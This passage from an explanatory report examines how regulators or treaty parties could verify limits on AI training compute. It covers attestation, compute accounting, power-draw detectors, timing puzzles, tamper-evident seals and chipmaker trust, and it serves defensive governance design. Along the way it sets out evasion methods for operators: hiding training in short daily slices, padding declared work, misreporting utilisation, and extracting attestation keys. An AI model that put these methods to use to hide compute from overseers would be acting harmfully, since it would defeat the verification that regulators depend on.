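| Secure meter | Quantity, chip by chip | Records it, or stops it if a licence depends on the count | Pass on the readings | Only unprotected counters on the H100 |
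| PAL\*M | Software or model, kind of work | Records it | Run the measuring software and pass on its reports | Works on one GPU |
| Guarantee processor with an interlock | All five, in principle | Can stop it | Accept the hardware and keep it up to date | Design, with a prototype that measures power |
| Weight snapshots | Quantity, kind of work | Records it | Keep the snapshots and data, and admit inspectors | Needs research |
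| Hashes of network traffic | Software or model, kind of work | Records it | Install the gateway, store the traffic and accept physical monitoring | Design, partly simulated |

Only the interlock could stop a breach without a separate licence, and it is among the furthest from practical use. PAL\*M works today, but an operator can avoid it by running something else.

### A yes or no without the secrets

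Developers are unlikely to accept any of these checks if a regulator or rival could use them to copy a model. Petrie and colleagues propose that the guarantee processors combine their records privately and release only a conclusion, such as that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations. In the example, the processors would compare the total in the log with 10^24 and sign either "under" or "over". The verifier would see "under" for both a run of 2 × 10^23 operations and one of 7 × 10^23.

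An answer like this can still leak information if the verifier can choose the questions. It can ask whether a total is above or below the middle of a range, then ask the same about the half that remains. Ten such questions narrow the range by a factor of about a thousand. The parties could prevent this by fixing the threshold in advance and allowing one answer per model.

PAL\*M protects secrets with hashes. A verifier can't reconstruct a model's weights from their hash, but anyone who already has a copy of a file can recognise its hash. The report may therefore reveal which public dataset a developer trained on. If the dataset is private, a trusted authority, which need not be the verifier, would have to examine the data and publish its hash before a verifier could know that the contents were acceptable.

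A regulator can test a finished model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. O'Gara and colleagues describe a TEE that receives the developer's weights and the regulator's questions and releases only the result, so the developer cannot train the model to pass those particular questions.

A job is harder to keep private if automated software classifies it as forbidden. When that classification is wrong, the developer may have to reveal the job to show that it was permitted. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead construct a small, harmless job that the software misclassifies in the same way. This may not satisfy a suspicious verifier, because a flaw in the software doesn't prove that the original job was permitted.

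The checking equipment is another risk. A meter that holds a single number has little to leak, but a guarantee processor with access to the chip's memory could expose the weights if an attacker took it over. O'Gara and colleagues warn that greater access for monitoring increases this danger. They recommend publishing the mechanisms' designs so that developers can see what information leaves the chip. They also note that a chip could enforce an agreed rule locally, which would reduce the need to send reports.

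## Can the checks show that nothing else is running?

An attestation report or a signed usage log can be accurate about one job while another runs alongside it. Suppose the operator of the example data centre serves the approved model in a confidential virtual machine and every report passes. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor, the host program that creates virtual machines, could start a second confidential virtual machine on the same server, with a different model and no monitoring. The hardware hides each virtual machine's contents from the other, so the approved one cannot report what the second is running. GPUs with confidential mode switched off send no reports.

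In a June 2026 post written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z calls the missing property completeness, meaning an upper bound on the computation the operator doesn't declare. In the example the bound has to be very low, because 1% of the data centre, running at 10^17 operations a second, would perform 10^24 operations in about 116 days, which the post rounds to 100.

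The operator could get its 1% of the compute by setting aside a hundred of its 10,000 chips. A verifier with a register of every chip would notice that those hundred never reported. But the operator could also take all 10,000 chips off the approved service for 14 minutes a day. The register would not reveal this, because every chip would report normally for the rest of the day.

### Adding up the chip-hours

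The usual answer is compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which the operator keeps a registry of what its chips have done and the verifier checks the entries. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

If the hidden work could be spread over a period of T seconds, the share of capacity that the verifier can leave unexplained is

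f < 10^24 / (10^19 × T)

For a 30-day month, f is 3.9%, but for a year it is only 0.3%, because small gaps add up. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, the verifier could tolerate ten times as much.

IAPS describes an audit of cloud companies' records that multiplies a chip's peak speed by its utilisation, the seconds it was active and the number of chips to estimate the total computation. That may be good enough when the customer is under suspicion and the provider is not. But the provider supplies the last three figures, and could hide a tenth of the work by reporting 36% utilisation instead of 40%.

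Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for ways to avoid relying on the operator's figures. In one of their methods, the verifier uses power meters to count the hours in which the chips were active, and compares the total with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

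Utilisation is the difficult term, because it ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. Suppose the verifier assumes 50%, and the operator declares enough work to fill a month at that rate. If its engineers have secretly reached 55%, they finish the declared work with about 9% of the month left. In that time they can run another 1.3 × 10^24 operations at 55% utilisation, which exceeds the limit.

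Baker and colleagues would therefore assume high utilisation. This protects the verifier but penalises an honest operator with mediocre engineers, because it could not account for all its computing hours. They suggest giving such operators technical help, but between rival states that would mean handing over technology.

Training makes the total even harder to interpret, because chips often do the same calculation twice. A training step runs forward through the model and then backward to work out how to adjust the weights, and the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing and fetching those results can be slower than calculating them again, so developers often discard some and recompute them. Suppose a declared run needs six units of arithmetic and repeats two of them, for a total of eight. An operator that stored the results instead could use those two extra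 units for a hidden job, and the total would still be eight.

The verifier could forbid the repeats, but that would make honest training much less efficient. It could instead cap the ratio of total to necessary operations and accept that some hidden work might fit under the cap. Serving a model normally involves no such repetition, so the accounts of a data centre that only serves models should be easier to check.

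### Is the declared work real?

An operator can also hide a job by declaring work that it never did. The usual check is to recompute a random sample of the declared work. The verifier can repeat the training steps between two consecutive saved copies of the model, or rerun some of the prompts if the declared work was serving. If the operator had falsified 1% of all its entries, rerunning a few hundred would very probably expose it, as with the sample of chips in Shavit's scheme, provided that rerunning a false entry always shows it to be false.

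Rerunning the work requires the operator to hand over its models, data and code, so Scher and Thiergart would do it in a data centre that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply and secure the computers while the operator controlled the room around them, including every cable and person leaving it. This arrangement would allow a lot of data in but little more than the verdict out.

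An operator can exaggerate its work in an entry that passes this test. It might claim the same job twice, pad the code with unneeded calculations that it doesn't run, or declare answers that it could have predicted with less computation. Verifiers could look for duplicates and ask for the model's intermediate results as well as its answers. Baker and colleagues consider padded code the hardest of these to detect.

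Recomputation makes the declared hours more trustworthy, which leaves fewer hours in which an undeclared job could have run, but it never finds such a job directly.

### Recognising training from its traces

Another approach is to look for the hidden job itself. Training and serving produce different patterns in a chip's power draw, memory traffic and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using data from cooperative settings. As of April 2026, he had found no systematic test against operators who deliberately disguise their work.

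Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98.2% accuracy using the telemetry built into Nvidia GPUs, but those readings come through the operator's machine. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that weakness in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by attaching a probe to the power supply of one H200. They recorded seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI programs for five seconds at a time, and identified the type of work with 97% accuracy on models the classifier was not trained on.

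Both classifiers caught most disguised training but did badly against some disguises they had not been trained on. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that detection fell to 43% in the worst case for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, and to between 48% and 88% for Gargiulo and Kulp's. Adding a test for each update of the model's weights brought detection for Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier back to at least 98%.

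Kimpson built a detector that learns only what the permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so the verifier does not have to anticipate disguises. He recorded 23.4 hours of current draw from one H200 while it served a small model, sat idle or ran training, which was sometimes disguised in one of five ways. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When run as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the serving work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

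If all 10,000 chips in the example had this rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. But it could use a much less sensitive rule, because the operator needs 14 minutes a day on every chip for months, and the verifier does not have to catch each episode within seconds.

The detector's weak point is the recording of permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the operator's chips. If the operator slips some training into the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. An omitted permitted activity is easier to notice, because it makes the monitor raise constant alarms. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator that studies it and adjusts its disguise.

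*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the same problem for a whole data centre, where one dominant job, either training or serving, runs alongside smaller training jobs. The model is therefore relevant to detecting whether an operator has turned the entire data centre over to training, but much less so to detecting a hidden workload that uses 1% of it.

### Energy as a budget

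Every operation uses energy, so a power meter might also limit the amount of hidden work, whatever its timing. But the energy an operation uses varies with the numbers the chip multiplies, their precision, where they are stored in memory, and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation would remain possible even with a perfect meter.

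To avoid accusing honest operators, the verifier has to allow for the declared work at its most expensive. The operator can run that work at its cheapest and spend the difference:

hidden operations ≤ ((c_high − c_low) × declared operations + s) / c_hidden

Here c_high and c_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy use of a declared operation, c_hidden is the lowest energy use of a hidden one, and s is any energy the operator can save on cooling and other overheads. Suppose an operator declares 100 operations that might each use between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy. It can save 20 units and, if hidden operations use 0.5 units each, perform 40 of them without exceeding the expected total. The chips' spare time separately limits the hidden work.

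On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, the worst-case bound on hidden work was 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for declared work. The bound can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. An actual schedule that matched the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. With the most restrictions on the operator, including reruns of the declared work at the chip's observed settings, the bound fell to 0.059. In the example data centre, that would still leave room for 10^24 hidden operations in about 20 days.

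The energy bound contrasts with Kimpson's 99.9% because total energy leaves out how the current varies from moment to moment, which is where training shows up most clearly. But the bound already assumes an operator doing its best to cheat, while Kimpson's detector has not yet been tested against one.

### Puzzles that a busy chip answers late

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that neither the host nor the GPU's firmware is trustworthy. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, instead of reading the chip's counters. A hidden job competes for the same circuits and delays the answer.

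Three of the four puzzles from Monfared and colleagues test the chip's arithmetic. One is a search for a number whose hash meets a target, which takes an unpredictable amount of time. Another is a long chain of calculations that each need the previous result, so its timing is much more regular. The third multiplies large matrices on the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI. When the researchers ran language models on the same GPU, the puzzle answers took longer, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

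The remaining puzzle tests memory, as follows.

1. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data, 60 gigabytes on an H100.
2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, it sends a fresh number.
3. The GPU has to compute a hash that depends on the number and the stored data.
4. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for another model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link.

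On the H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's memory, a gap that is easy to measure. Running a language model with 72 billion parameters, too big for the GPU's memory, pushed out some of the data, which made it detectable.

The arithmetic puzzles have to run continuously, so they use extra power and slow the permitted service. The memory test hardly affects power or speed, but it takes up three quarters of an H100's 80 gigabytes, so it is better suited to a chip that is supposed to be idle. Gloria Z suggests testing for the approved model's weights, which have to be in memory anyway, though a small hidden model might still fit beside them.

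Monfared and colleagues did not set a threshold for a suspicious delay or measure error rates, and they describe their results as indicators, not proof. Their method of recognising hardware identifies the type of GPU but not the individual chip, so an operator with a few spare H100s could use them to answer checks meant for the busy ones, unless each answer carried a signature that only the right chip could produce.

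### Making the remainder less useful

If a verifier cannot account for every chip-hour, it can try to stop the unaccounted hours from adding up to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart favour doing this by limiting the network. A group of chips could exchange data freely among themselves, but their connection to everything else would be just fast enough for text answers and too slow for the updates that chips share in training.

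At the speeds in the example, a group of 128 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 90 days, so the groups would have to be much smaller. The limit may also weaken with time because, according to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

### What the verifier needs from the operator

Most of this evidence avoids relying on the operator's word but still depends on the operator's permission.

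| Evidence | What the operator has to allow |
|---|---|
| Recomputation | Access to models, data and code for every sampled job |
| Readings built into the GPU | Monitoring software on its servers |
| Timing and memory puzzles | Messages to the chips, and time or memory to solve the puzzles |
| Power probes | Installation and protection of the probes, and recordings of permitted work |
| Network limits and taps | Equipment on the cables, and inspections for hidden connections |
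| Infrared images, trade records and intelligence | Nothing |

A power probe requires access to the site but little help from the operator afterwards, because it works whatever software is running. Recomputation and puzzles require the operator's help every time. If the operator refuses all cooperation, only the sources in the last row may remain, and those are better at finding an undeclared building than at showing how 1% of a known one is being used.

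Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with good access can often make up for immature technology. If the operator agreed to let them in, inspectors could count chips and look for unmetered power cables immediately, whereas most of the technical methods need years of work.

### Six layers that fail for different reasons

Baker and colleagues expect any single method to have gaps, so they propose six layers of verification.

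| Layer | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Flaws in complex chips, and suppliers that the verifier may not trust |
| Taps on the network between chips | The best positions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power and other physical signals | Imprecise, with unsolved problems of interpretation |
| Whistleblower programmes | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
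| Interviews with staff | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to check |

Attestation, on-chip meters, licences and signed location checks all belong to the first layer. They share the chip's keys and firmware, so one flaw could defeat all four. Three checks that each miss 20% of violations would all miss the same violation only 0.8% of the time if their failures were unrelated, but 20% of the time if the same flaw caused every failure.

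This is why Baker and colleagues want layers that fail independently. A forged signature does not change the current in a power cable, and someone who knows about the forgery may report it. The layers can also reinforce one another, because tampering with thousands of chips takes people, any of whom could report it. Large AI projects already involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, though automation may reduce the number a project needs.

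Each layer also has to do four jobs: confirm that declared work took place, confirm that it followed the rules, show that the known chips did nothing else, and show that there are no hidden chips. An operator will target whichever job has the weakest checks, so several strong checks on declared work would achieve little if nobody looked for undeclared work.

Even all six layers together might miss the violation in the example, which involves a hundred chips for four months. Baker and colleagues designed the layers for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they acknowledge that small jobs could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Only the chip's own features and the network taps might be precise enough to detect such jobs.

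### Removing the unattested mode

A chipmaker could instead close the gap by building chips with no unattested mode. Every job would have to run under firmware that the operator could not replace and that would sign a certificate describing the job.

The operator might still withhold a certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest that the chip keep a count of the certificates it issues, which nobody can reduce. If the count stood at 4,812 and the operator handed over 4,811 certificates, the verifier would know that one was missing. The chip could also slow down unless the verifier confirmed receiving recent certificates, as with an expiring licence. The second virtual machine would then be visible to the verifier, because its work on the GPU would produce certificates too.

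These certificates would be useful only if they described the work correctly. The firmware would have to find the model and the training data in the chip's memory, even if the operator had disguised them. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems.

The change would also burden ordinary users. If the permanent mode slowed training by about 10%, as Asad and Grunseid measured for Nvidia's confidential mode, an operator with 10,000 chips would need about $30 million of extra chips, at $30,000 each, to make up the loss. Programmers would lose the GPU's performance counters unless the chipmaker provided them in another form. A university laboratory with no connection to any dangerous project would have to produce a record of every experiment, and if the chip waited for a receipt, a fault in the verifier's system could interrupt the work.

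Replacing chips already in use would be another expense, because flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Exempting small, isolated clusters would spare most ordinary users, but it would bring back an unattested mode. Permanent encryption could also undermine network taps, another of the layers, because they are useful only if the verifier can read the traffic between chips. Either the operator would have to share the keys, at some risk to its own secrets, or the verifier would lose an independent check on the chip.

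## Does attestation hold when the operator has the machine in hand?

A chip that attested to every job would still sit in the operator's building, perhaps for years. The operator could open the server, attach instruments to it, and try another server if the first attempt failed. Chipmakers designed commercial TEEs mainly to keep out hostile software, such as a host program that tries to read a tenant's memory, not to withstand physical attacks by the operator. They rely on the data centre's guards and cameras to keep people away from the hardware, but when a regulator is checking the operator, the operator controls those guards and cameras.

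Gloria Z writes that the adversary in confidential computing is a dishonest provider who wants to cut commercial corners, whereas under a treaty it is a state that wants to train models in secret, may have had access to the data centre long before any inspector arrives, and can pressure chipmakers.

### What the chipmakers leave out

Intel says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against physical attacks. It published this limit in 2021 and does not plan to list such attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. AMD takes a similar view of SEV-SNP, its technology for confidential virtual machines. In December 2025 it released firmware fixes for a flaw that requires physical access to exploit, but its bulletin, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, describes the flaw as outside the threat model and the fixes as an extra precaution.

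Nvidia's GPU protection has the same limit. Its threat model follows the CPU's and excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). Researchers who build on these products often make the same exclusion. For example, Chantasantitam and colleagues put physical attacks outside the scope of PAL\*M, their system for certifying how a model was trained.

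In 2025, researchers with physical access and cheap equipment extracted attestation keys from current server processors. With those keys, they could pass GPU attestation for work done outside the hardware's protection. SecurityWeek, reporting on part of this research, wrote that software and firmware updates cannot fix the weakness.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. That seems a little unfair to the manufacturers, whose documents had already stated the limit on protection against physical access. But the objection applies fully to anyone who wants to use these products to enforce conditions on the owner of the building that houses them.

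### Why custody matters

A verifier trusts an attestation report because only the chip should hold the signing key, and the chip should sign only what it has measured. If someone else may have the key, a valid signature alone no longer shows that the reported state is real. A fresh nonce doesn't help, because whoever holds the key can sign that too. Revoking the chip's certificate works only after someone has discovered the theft.

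The verifier therefore also has to know who has had physical control of the machine, or its custody. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, treats custody as a separate layer on top of memory protection and attestation. CPU makers supply the lower two layers but not custody. For example, Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines. According to the post, anyone could run it in a basement and get an attestation that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

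The post also reviews how blockchain networks that rely on TEEs responded to the 2025 findings. Some of these networks had relied on attestation to let strangers contribute machines. Every network that published a response either already had controls on who could join beyond requiring a valid attestation report, or added them afterwards.

A regulator needs to check the operators it distrusts, so it can't exclude them. It has to make tampering visible, make it harder, or put someone else in charge of the machines.

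### Seals and inspection

O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-evident if it doesn't prevent tampering but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Most data centres already have cameras. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI servers would take two to ten person-years, and that the result could be in use in one to three years.

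Seals are imperfect, and people can apparently defeat some of those used in the Cold War. Petrie and Aarne think it would still be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

Repairs are a more ordinary problem, because they give the operator a legitimate reason to open servers. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. At the same rate per chip, the 10,000 chips in the example data centre would have about five interruptions a day. Many would not require opening a server, but an inspector could not wait beside the racks for those that did. The operator could instead move faulty servers to a monitored repair room, where an inspector would check the old seals and attach new ones.

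A new seal also cannot show what happened before an inspector attached it. If the operator copied a key before then, the copy will still work. For Intel processors, a factory reset gives the machine a new identity, so the verifier could demand a reset just before sealing and reject reports made under the old identity. Machines that cannot be reset this way would need sealing at the factory and monitoring in transit.

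### Enclosures that respond

A tamper-evident seal may be enough if the verifier only wants reliable records of past work, but not to enforce a licence, because an operator who no longer minds being caught can break the seal, bypass the licensing circuit and keep computing. Petrie and Aarne therefore distinguish tamper evidence from tamper response, in which the hardware reacts to a break-in.

In the flexHEG design, a secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip and the guarantee processor that supervises it. A fine mesh of conducting wire might run through the enclosure's walls. Cutting the mesh would change its electrical properties, and a sensor would trigger the tamper response. Other sensors could watch for radiation, lasers or sudden changes in temperature or voltage. A battery would keep the sensors working while the machine was unplugged.

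How the enclosure should respond to tampering depends on what it is protecting. Erasing the keys protects a model's weights and prevents the chip from signing further reports, but a chip without keys might still be able to compute. To enforce a limit on future use, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently before the intruder reached the mechanism that enforces the limit. Petrie and Aarne suggest using stored electrical charge to burn out critical circuits, or spreading tiny one-time switches through the chip. Designers could retrofit the stored charge, but the switches would require a new chip.

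Another version replaces the battery with a physically unclonable function, which derives a secret key from small, random variations in a piece of hardware. If the key came from the mesh, cutting the mesh would destroy the key. But deriving the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks. The chip would also have to depend on the key for something essential, such as decrypting its firmware, and a single leaked copy of the decrypted firmware could make every opened chip usable again.

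AI chips are awkward to enclose because they produce so much heat, up to 1,200 watts each for Nvidia's B200. Air cooling needs openings, although a metal foam could let air through while blocking a straight path for tools. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

A sealed enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around each chip, but it will need opening for repairs more often. If each chip has a 1% chance of needing a repair in a given year, a sealed server with eight chips has about an 8% chance of needing at least one, and a sealed rack with 72 chips has about a 52% chance. Manufacturers could include spare chips so that the rack keeps working after a few failures. A larger enclosure also gives an intruder access to more chips at once.

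False alarms would be expensive if the response destroyed the chip. If each of 10,000 individually enclosed chips had a false alarm once in a thousand years on average, the data centre would lose about ten chips a year, worth $300,000 at $30,000 each. The operator might tolerate that loss, but it would probably worry more that a hostile government could trigger the mechanism on purpose.

Small devices with this kind of protection already exist. Petrie and Aarne count four cryptographic processors with the highest rating under the American security standard FIPS 140, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these four, but researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. They cannot say how much an attack would cost per chip, which would matter to treaty negotiators.

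### Better encryption in the processor

Chipmakers could also remove the weakness behind the 2025 findings by strengthening memory encryption. That requires changing the encryption engine inside the processor, so existing servers would not benefit. Intel says an integrity mode on its newer server processors adds protection against some of the attacks, but it doesn't present this as a complete remedy.

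Strong encryption is slower and harder to apply to large amounts of memory. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that an earlier Intel design for consumer machines resisted this class of attack, but that Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a hardware fix was not realistic as of 2026.

It is less clear how well GPUs protect their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100's main memory is unprotected and that Nvidia's Blackwell generation encrypts it, although no Blackwell chip was available in confidential mode for testing. *CloakLM* (2026) contradicts this, saying that both generations control which software can read the memory but store its contents unencrypted because of the overhead of encrypting every access. That explanation is plausible, since Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting this traffic would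 need computation equal to about 11% of an H100's capacity. A verifier should probably assume that the memory is unencrypted until Nvidia publishes enough detail to settle the question.

### Endorsement by a known host

Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, leaves the hardware unchanged and identifies the organisation that controls it. It uses the unique identifier in every recent TEE-capable server processor.

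1. An organisation with a well-guarded data centre reads the processor's identifier from data that the chipmaker has signed, and checks that signature.
2. It issues its own certificate for the identifier and makes the certificate available to verifiers.
3. A verifier carries out ordinary attestation.
4. The verifier then checks the organisation's certificate and compares its identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. If they differ, it rejects the machine.

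Suppose an attacker steals a key from a server in their own home and claims that the server belongs to a cloud company. The chipmaker's certificate ties the key to the home server's identifier, and the cloud company has issued no certificate for that identifier, so the claim fails. The cloud company can also revoke its certificate when it sells a server or discovers a problem, without waiting for the chipmaker.

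Sakurai built a prototype for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds for Intel's confidential virtual machines, 36% more than ordinary verification alone, and no operation took more than 10 milliseconds. Registering a processor took about 6 to 7 milliseconds. Even with two processors in each of the example's 1,250 servers, the cryptographic part of registration would take less than 20 seconds. (Sakurai tested the Arm version only in emulation, because no production hardware was available.)

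The results show that the method is fast and easy to add. They don't cover the guards at the data centre, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines. The prototype covers only CPUs, so a verifier would need a similar arrangement for the GPUs.

Several companies and groups offer related schemes. AMD can give a registered cloud provider a signing key that identifies the provider, but only for AMD processors. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, now part of its attestation software, let any owner sign for its machines, but only those with Intel processors. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of independent organisations, relies on witnesses who confirm where each machine is. This avoids relying on a single host's claim, but somebody has to visit every machine, and adding a machine to the registry requires a majority vote.

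### When the host is the suspect

TEE Anchor works well if a trusted cloud company runs the machines and the verifier suspects someone outside the company. If the verifier suspects the operator, the operator's certificate shows only that the machine belongs to the party with a motive to tamper. The verifier would need a certificate from someone else, perhaps an inspectorate that had sealed the server and would revoke the certificate if the seal broke. This extension is sensible, but it requires the operator to let the inspectorate in.

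| Remedy | What the operator has to do | If the operator stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and inspection | Admit inspectors and leave the seals intact | The verifier notices, but the chips keep working |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | Install enclosed hardware and accept limits on repairs | A break-in erases the keys or disables the chip, if the response works |
| Stronger memory encryption | Buy new processors | The encryption still works, but so do older processors |
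| Endorsement by an independent custodian | Give the custodian control of the machines or regular access | The custodian revokes the certificate, but the chips keep working |

The remedies available soonest therefore depend on the operator's cooperation. A government could make access a legal duty or a condition of buying chips, but an operator who refused would still have working machines. Enclosures and better encryption require less cooperation after installation, but no AI chip on the market has the full enclosure that Petrie and Aarne describe.

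### Who made the key?

The chipmaker can certify keys and may have kept copies of them, so keeping the operator away from the key doesn't help if the chipmaker is willing to forge reports.

A government might compel a chip manufacturer to hand over the keys that sign attestation reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly retain the root keys for the processors they ship, and suggests that the American government could demand signing keys through a national security letter. Such a letter requires a company to hand over records and forbids it to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The post describes this use as speculative, and demanding signing keys goes beyond demanding records. But a foreign government can't rule it out from the attestation evidence, because a report signed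 with a copied key would look genuine.

How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. An American regulator checking an American company may be willing to trust Nvidia. If China had to check the same company under a treaty, it would be relying on a chipmaker subject to US law to verify that the US was complying. Gloria Z argues that a treaty probably can't depend entirely on chipmakers from one country.

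The parties could divide this trust by requiring several keys. For instance, a chip might carry one key certified by an American body and another certified by a Chinese one, and a report would count only if it was signed with both keys. Neither government could then forge a report alone. This protects against a dishonest key issuer but does little against an operator who can extract secrets from the chip, because one break-in might yield both keys.

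Physically unclonable functions could reduce the need to trust whoever installs the keys, because the chip would derive its own secret from variations in the silicon. Someone would still have to confirm that a public key came from a genuine chip rather than a computer imitating one. A research programme to build such a signing device is expected to take four years, according to the post.

### Open designs and finished chips

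The verifier also has to trust closed firmware. Gu and colleagues studied Nvidia's confidential mode and concluded that its proprietary components still hinder security analysis.

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a chip's root of trust, so anyone can examine them. A guarantee processor could use one of these designs without requiring Nvidia to publish the design of its whole GPU. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. She is fairly optimistic about this route because rivals that share a security component have often eventually made it public, as they did with encryption methods and the Linux kernel.

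A published design doesn't show that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne propose picking finished chips at random, scanning them physically and comparing them with the design. Sampling works well if every chip has the same back door, since any chip in the sample would contain it, but the back door is hard to recognise. O'Gara and colleagues observe that the growing complexity of chips makes it harder for attackers to find a particular security feature and for defenders to find malicious circuits.

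Inspectors who scan a sample of chips could miss the altered ones if the factory altered only some. If it altered one chip in a thousand, for example, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 26% chance of including an altered chip. If the scan destroyed the chips, the sample would cost $9 million at $30,000 each. Sampling small security processors would be much cheaper, which is a good reason to keep the part that everyone has to trust separate from the GPU.

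Petrie and Aarne suggest two further precautions. One is to use reprogrammable chips, which have a more uniform structure than ordinary ones, so an inspector might spot irregularities more easily. The other is to give each AI chip three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and decide by majority. One dishonest manufacturer could not then change the result alone, but it might still be able to sabotage the chip, and every extra processor adds cost.

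The design process also needs watching, because a state that expects to be inspected may insist on helping to design the equipment. Petrie and Aarne warn that such a state could introduce a subtle weakness to exploit later.

### Is it enough to detect tampering?

Ansari argues that protection can be imperfect, but should make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups. For states, it should ensure that tampering leaves evidence for an inspector to find, as in nuclear inspection. He reasons that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one would be uneconomic even for a state. He worries more about a back door added at the factory, because it could affect a whole production run.

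The argument is strongest when the operator needs many chips. To finish the forbidden training run in 28 hours, the operator in the example would have to tamper with all 1,250 servers. If inspectors opened five at random and recognised tampering only half the time, they would have a 97% chance of finding some.

But a patient operator could use a hundred chips for about four months and tamper with only 13 servers. Inspectors would then have to open about 260 of the 1,250 servers, or a fifth of the data centre, for a 95% chance of including an altered one. If they recognised tampering only half the time, they would have to open about 515 for the same chance of finding one. A small operation also involves fewer people who might reveal it. A few technicians could alter 13 servers, whereas dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the technical changes that let its cars cheat emissions tests.

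The 2025 findings also weaken Ansari's point about cost, at least for current equipment. His examples of state attacks involve specialised laboratories and work on individual chips, but obtaining an attestation key from a server processor took neither a state's budget nor changes to the silicon. An operator with its own technicians could probably repeat the attack on 13 servers, and perhaps on many more.

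Inspectors could still make this too risky to be worthwhile by returning at unpredictable times, if the traces of tampering last. If they opened a different tenth of the servers each month, they would have about a 75% chance of opening at least one of the 13 in the first month, and would almost certainly open one within four months. Even if they recognised tampering only half the time, their chance of detecting it within four months would be about 95%.

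Ansari's standard looks workable for limiting computation, as long as inspectors can enter regularly and someone punishes the violations they find. It works much less well for protecting secrets. Petrie and Aarne note that one compromised device may be enough to steal a model's weights, whereas evading a licensing scheme might require changes to thousands of chips or more. If only one server had been altered, inspectors who opened 260 would have about a 21% chance of including it.

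If the operator in the example used one altered server to obtain the key to the approved model, it could decrypt the weights and run them on any machine, without the approved software. Finding the server later and revoking its certificate would block future key releases, but the operator would still have the weights. Gloria Z considers AI harder to verify than nuclear material partly because a model is a collection of numbers that anyone can copy and carry across a border.

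Someone with a stolen attestation key could also use it to sign for more than one machine if the verifier checked signatures without recording which chip had made them. A register of chip identities would limit the damage, because the verifier could spot one chip apparently reporting from a hundred servers at once. A register cannot protect model weights that have already been copied out, so the owner of a particularly dangerous model would have reason to release the decryption key only to machines held by someone the owner trusts.
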